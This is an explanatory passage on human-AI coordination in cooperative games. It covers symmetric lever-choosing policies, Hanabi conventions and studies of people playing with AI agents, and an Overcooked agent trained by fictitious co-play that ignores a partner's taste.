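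Suppose ten levers with equal rewards carry the numbers 1 to 10, and a person pulls lever *i* with probability $q_i$. A policy that respects the symmetry has to pull each lever with probability 1/10, so it matches the person with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \tfrac{1}{10}\,q_i = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

however predictable the person is. If 40% of people chose lever 1, an agent that knew this could match them 40% of the time by always pulling lever 1. Likewise, the coin-tossing driver is the best symmetric choice in the road game, but crashes half the time in a country where everyone keeps left.

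In Hanabi, the order of the cards in a hand matters in a similar way. Players on hanab.live normally discard their oldest card that no hint has touched, called the "chop". A hint that touches this card can therefore mean "keep it". Treating all colours alike does not lead an agent to this convention, because many other conventions also do so.

People also keep their habits when a partner does not share them. Fukushima and colleagues analysed about 2,000 games in which 228 people had played with one of three hand-written agents, chosen at random for each game. Two agents chose hints to convey what the person should do, while the third, called Outer, just gave informative hints. With all three, people played cards that had about a 40% chance of failing, judging by the literal content of the hints. The actual failure rate was as low as 14.4% with one of the first two agents, but 34.4% with Outer.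 People took similar risks with Outer even though they had much less reason to. They might misread a purely grounded agent in the same way, even if the agent always interpreted their actions correctly.

The Hanabi proxies can't test for every human habit. They were trained on shuffled colours, so they could not learn to treat particular colours differently, and an agent that ignores colour names does no worse with them. If real players favour certain colours, a test with the proxies would miss it.

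Some habits come from tastes that the game's reward does not reflect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play kept adding onions to this player's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The agent had practised with partners of different skill and conventions, but they had all been trained to maximise the score.

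Even people who know a game well can struggle with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired Hanabi players anonymously with people and AI agents. Two agents built with human data outscored experts overall, though each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts clearly led only when playing with other experts. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategies after games, so their skill depends partly on conventions that a newcomer has not learned.
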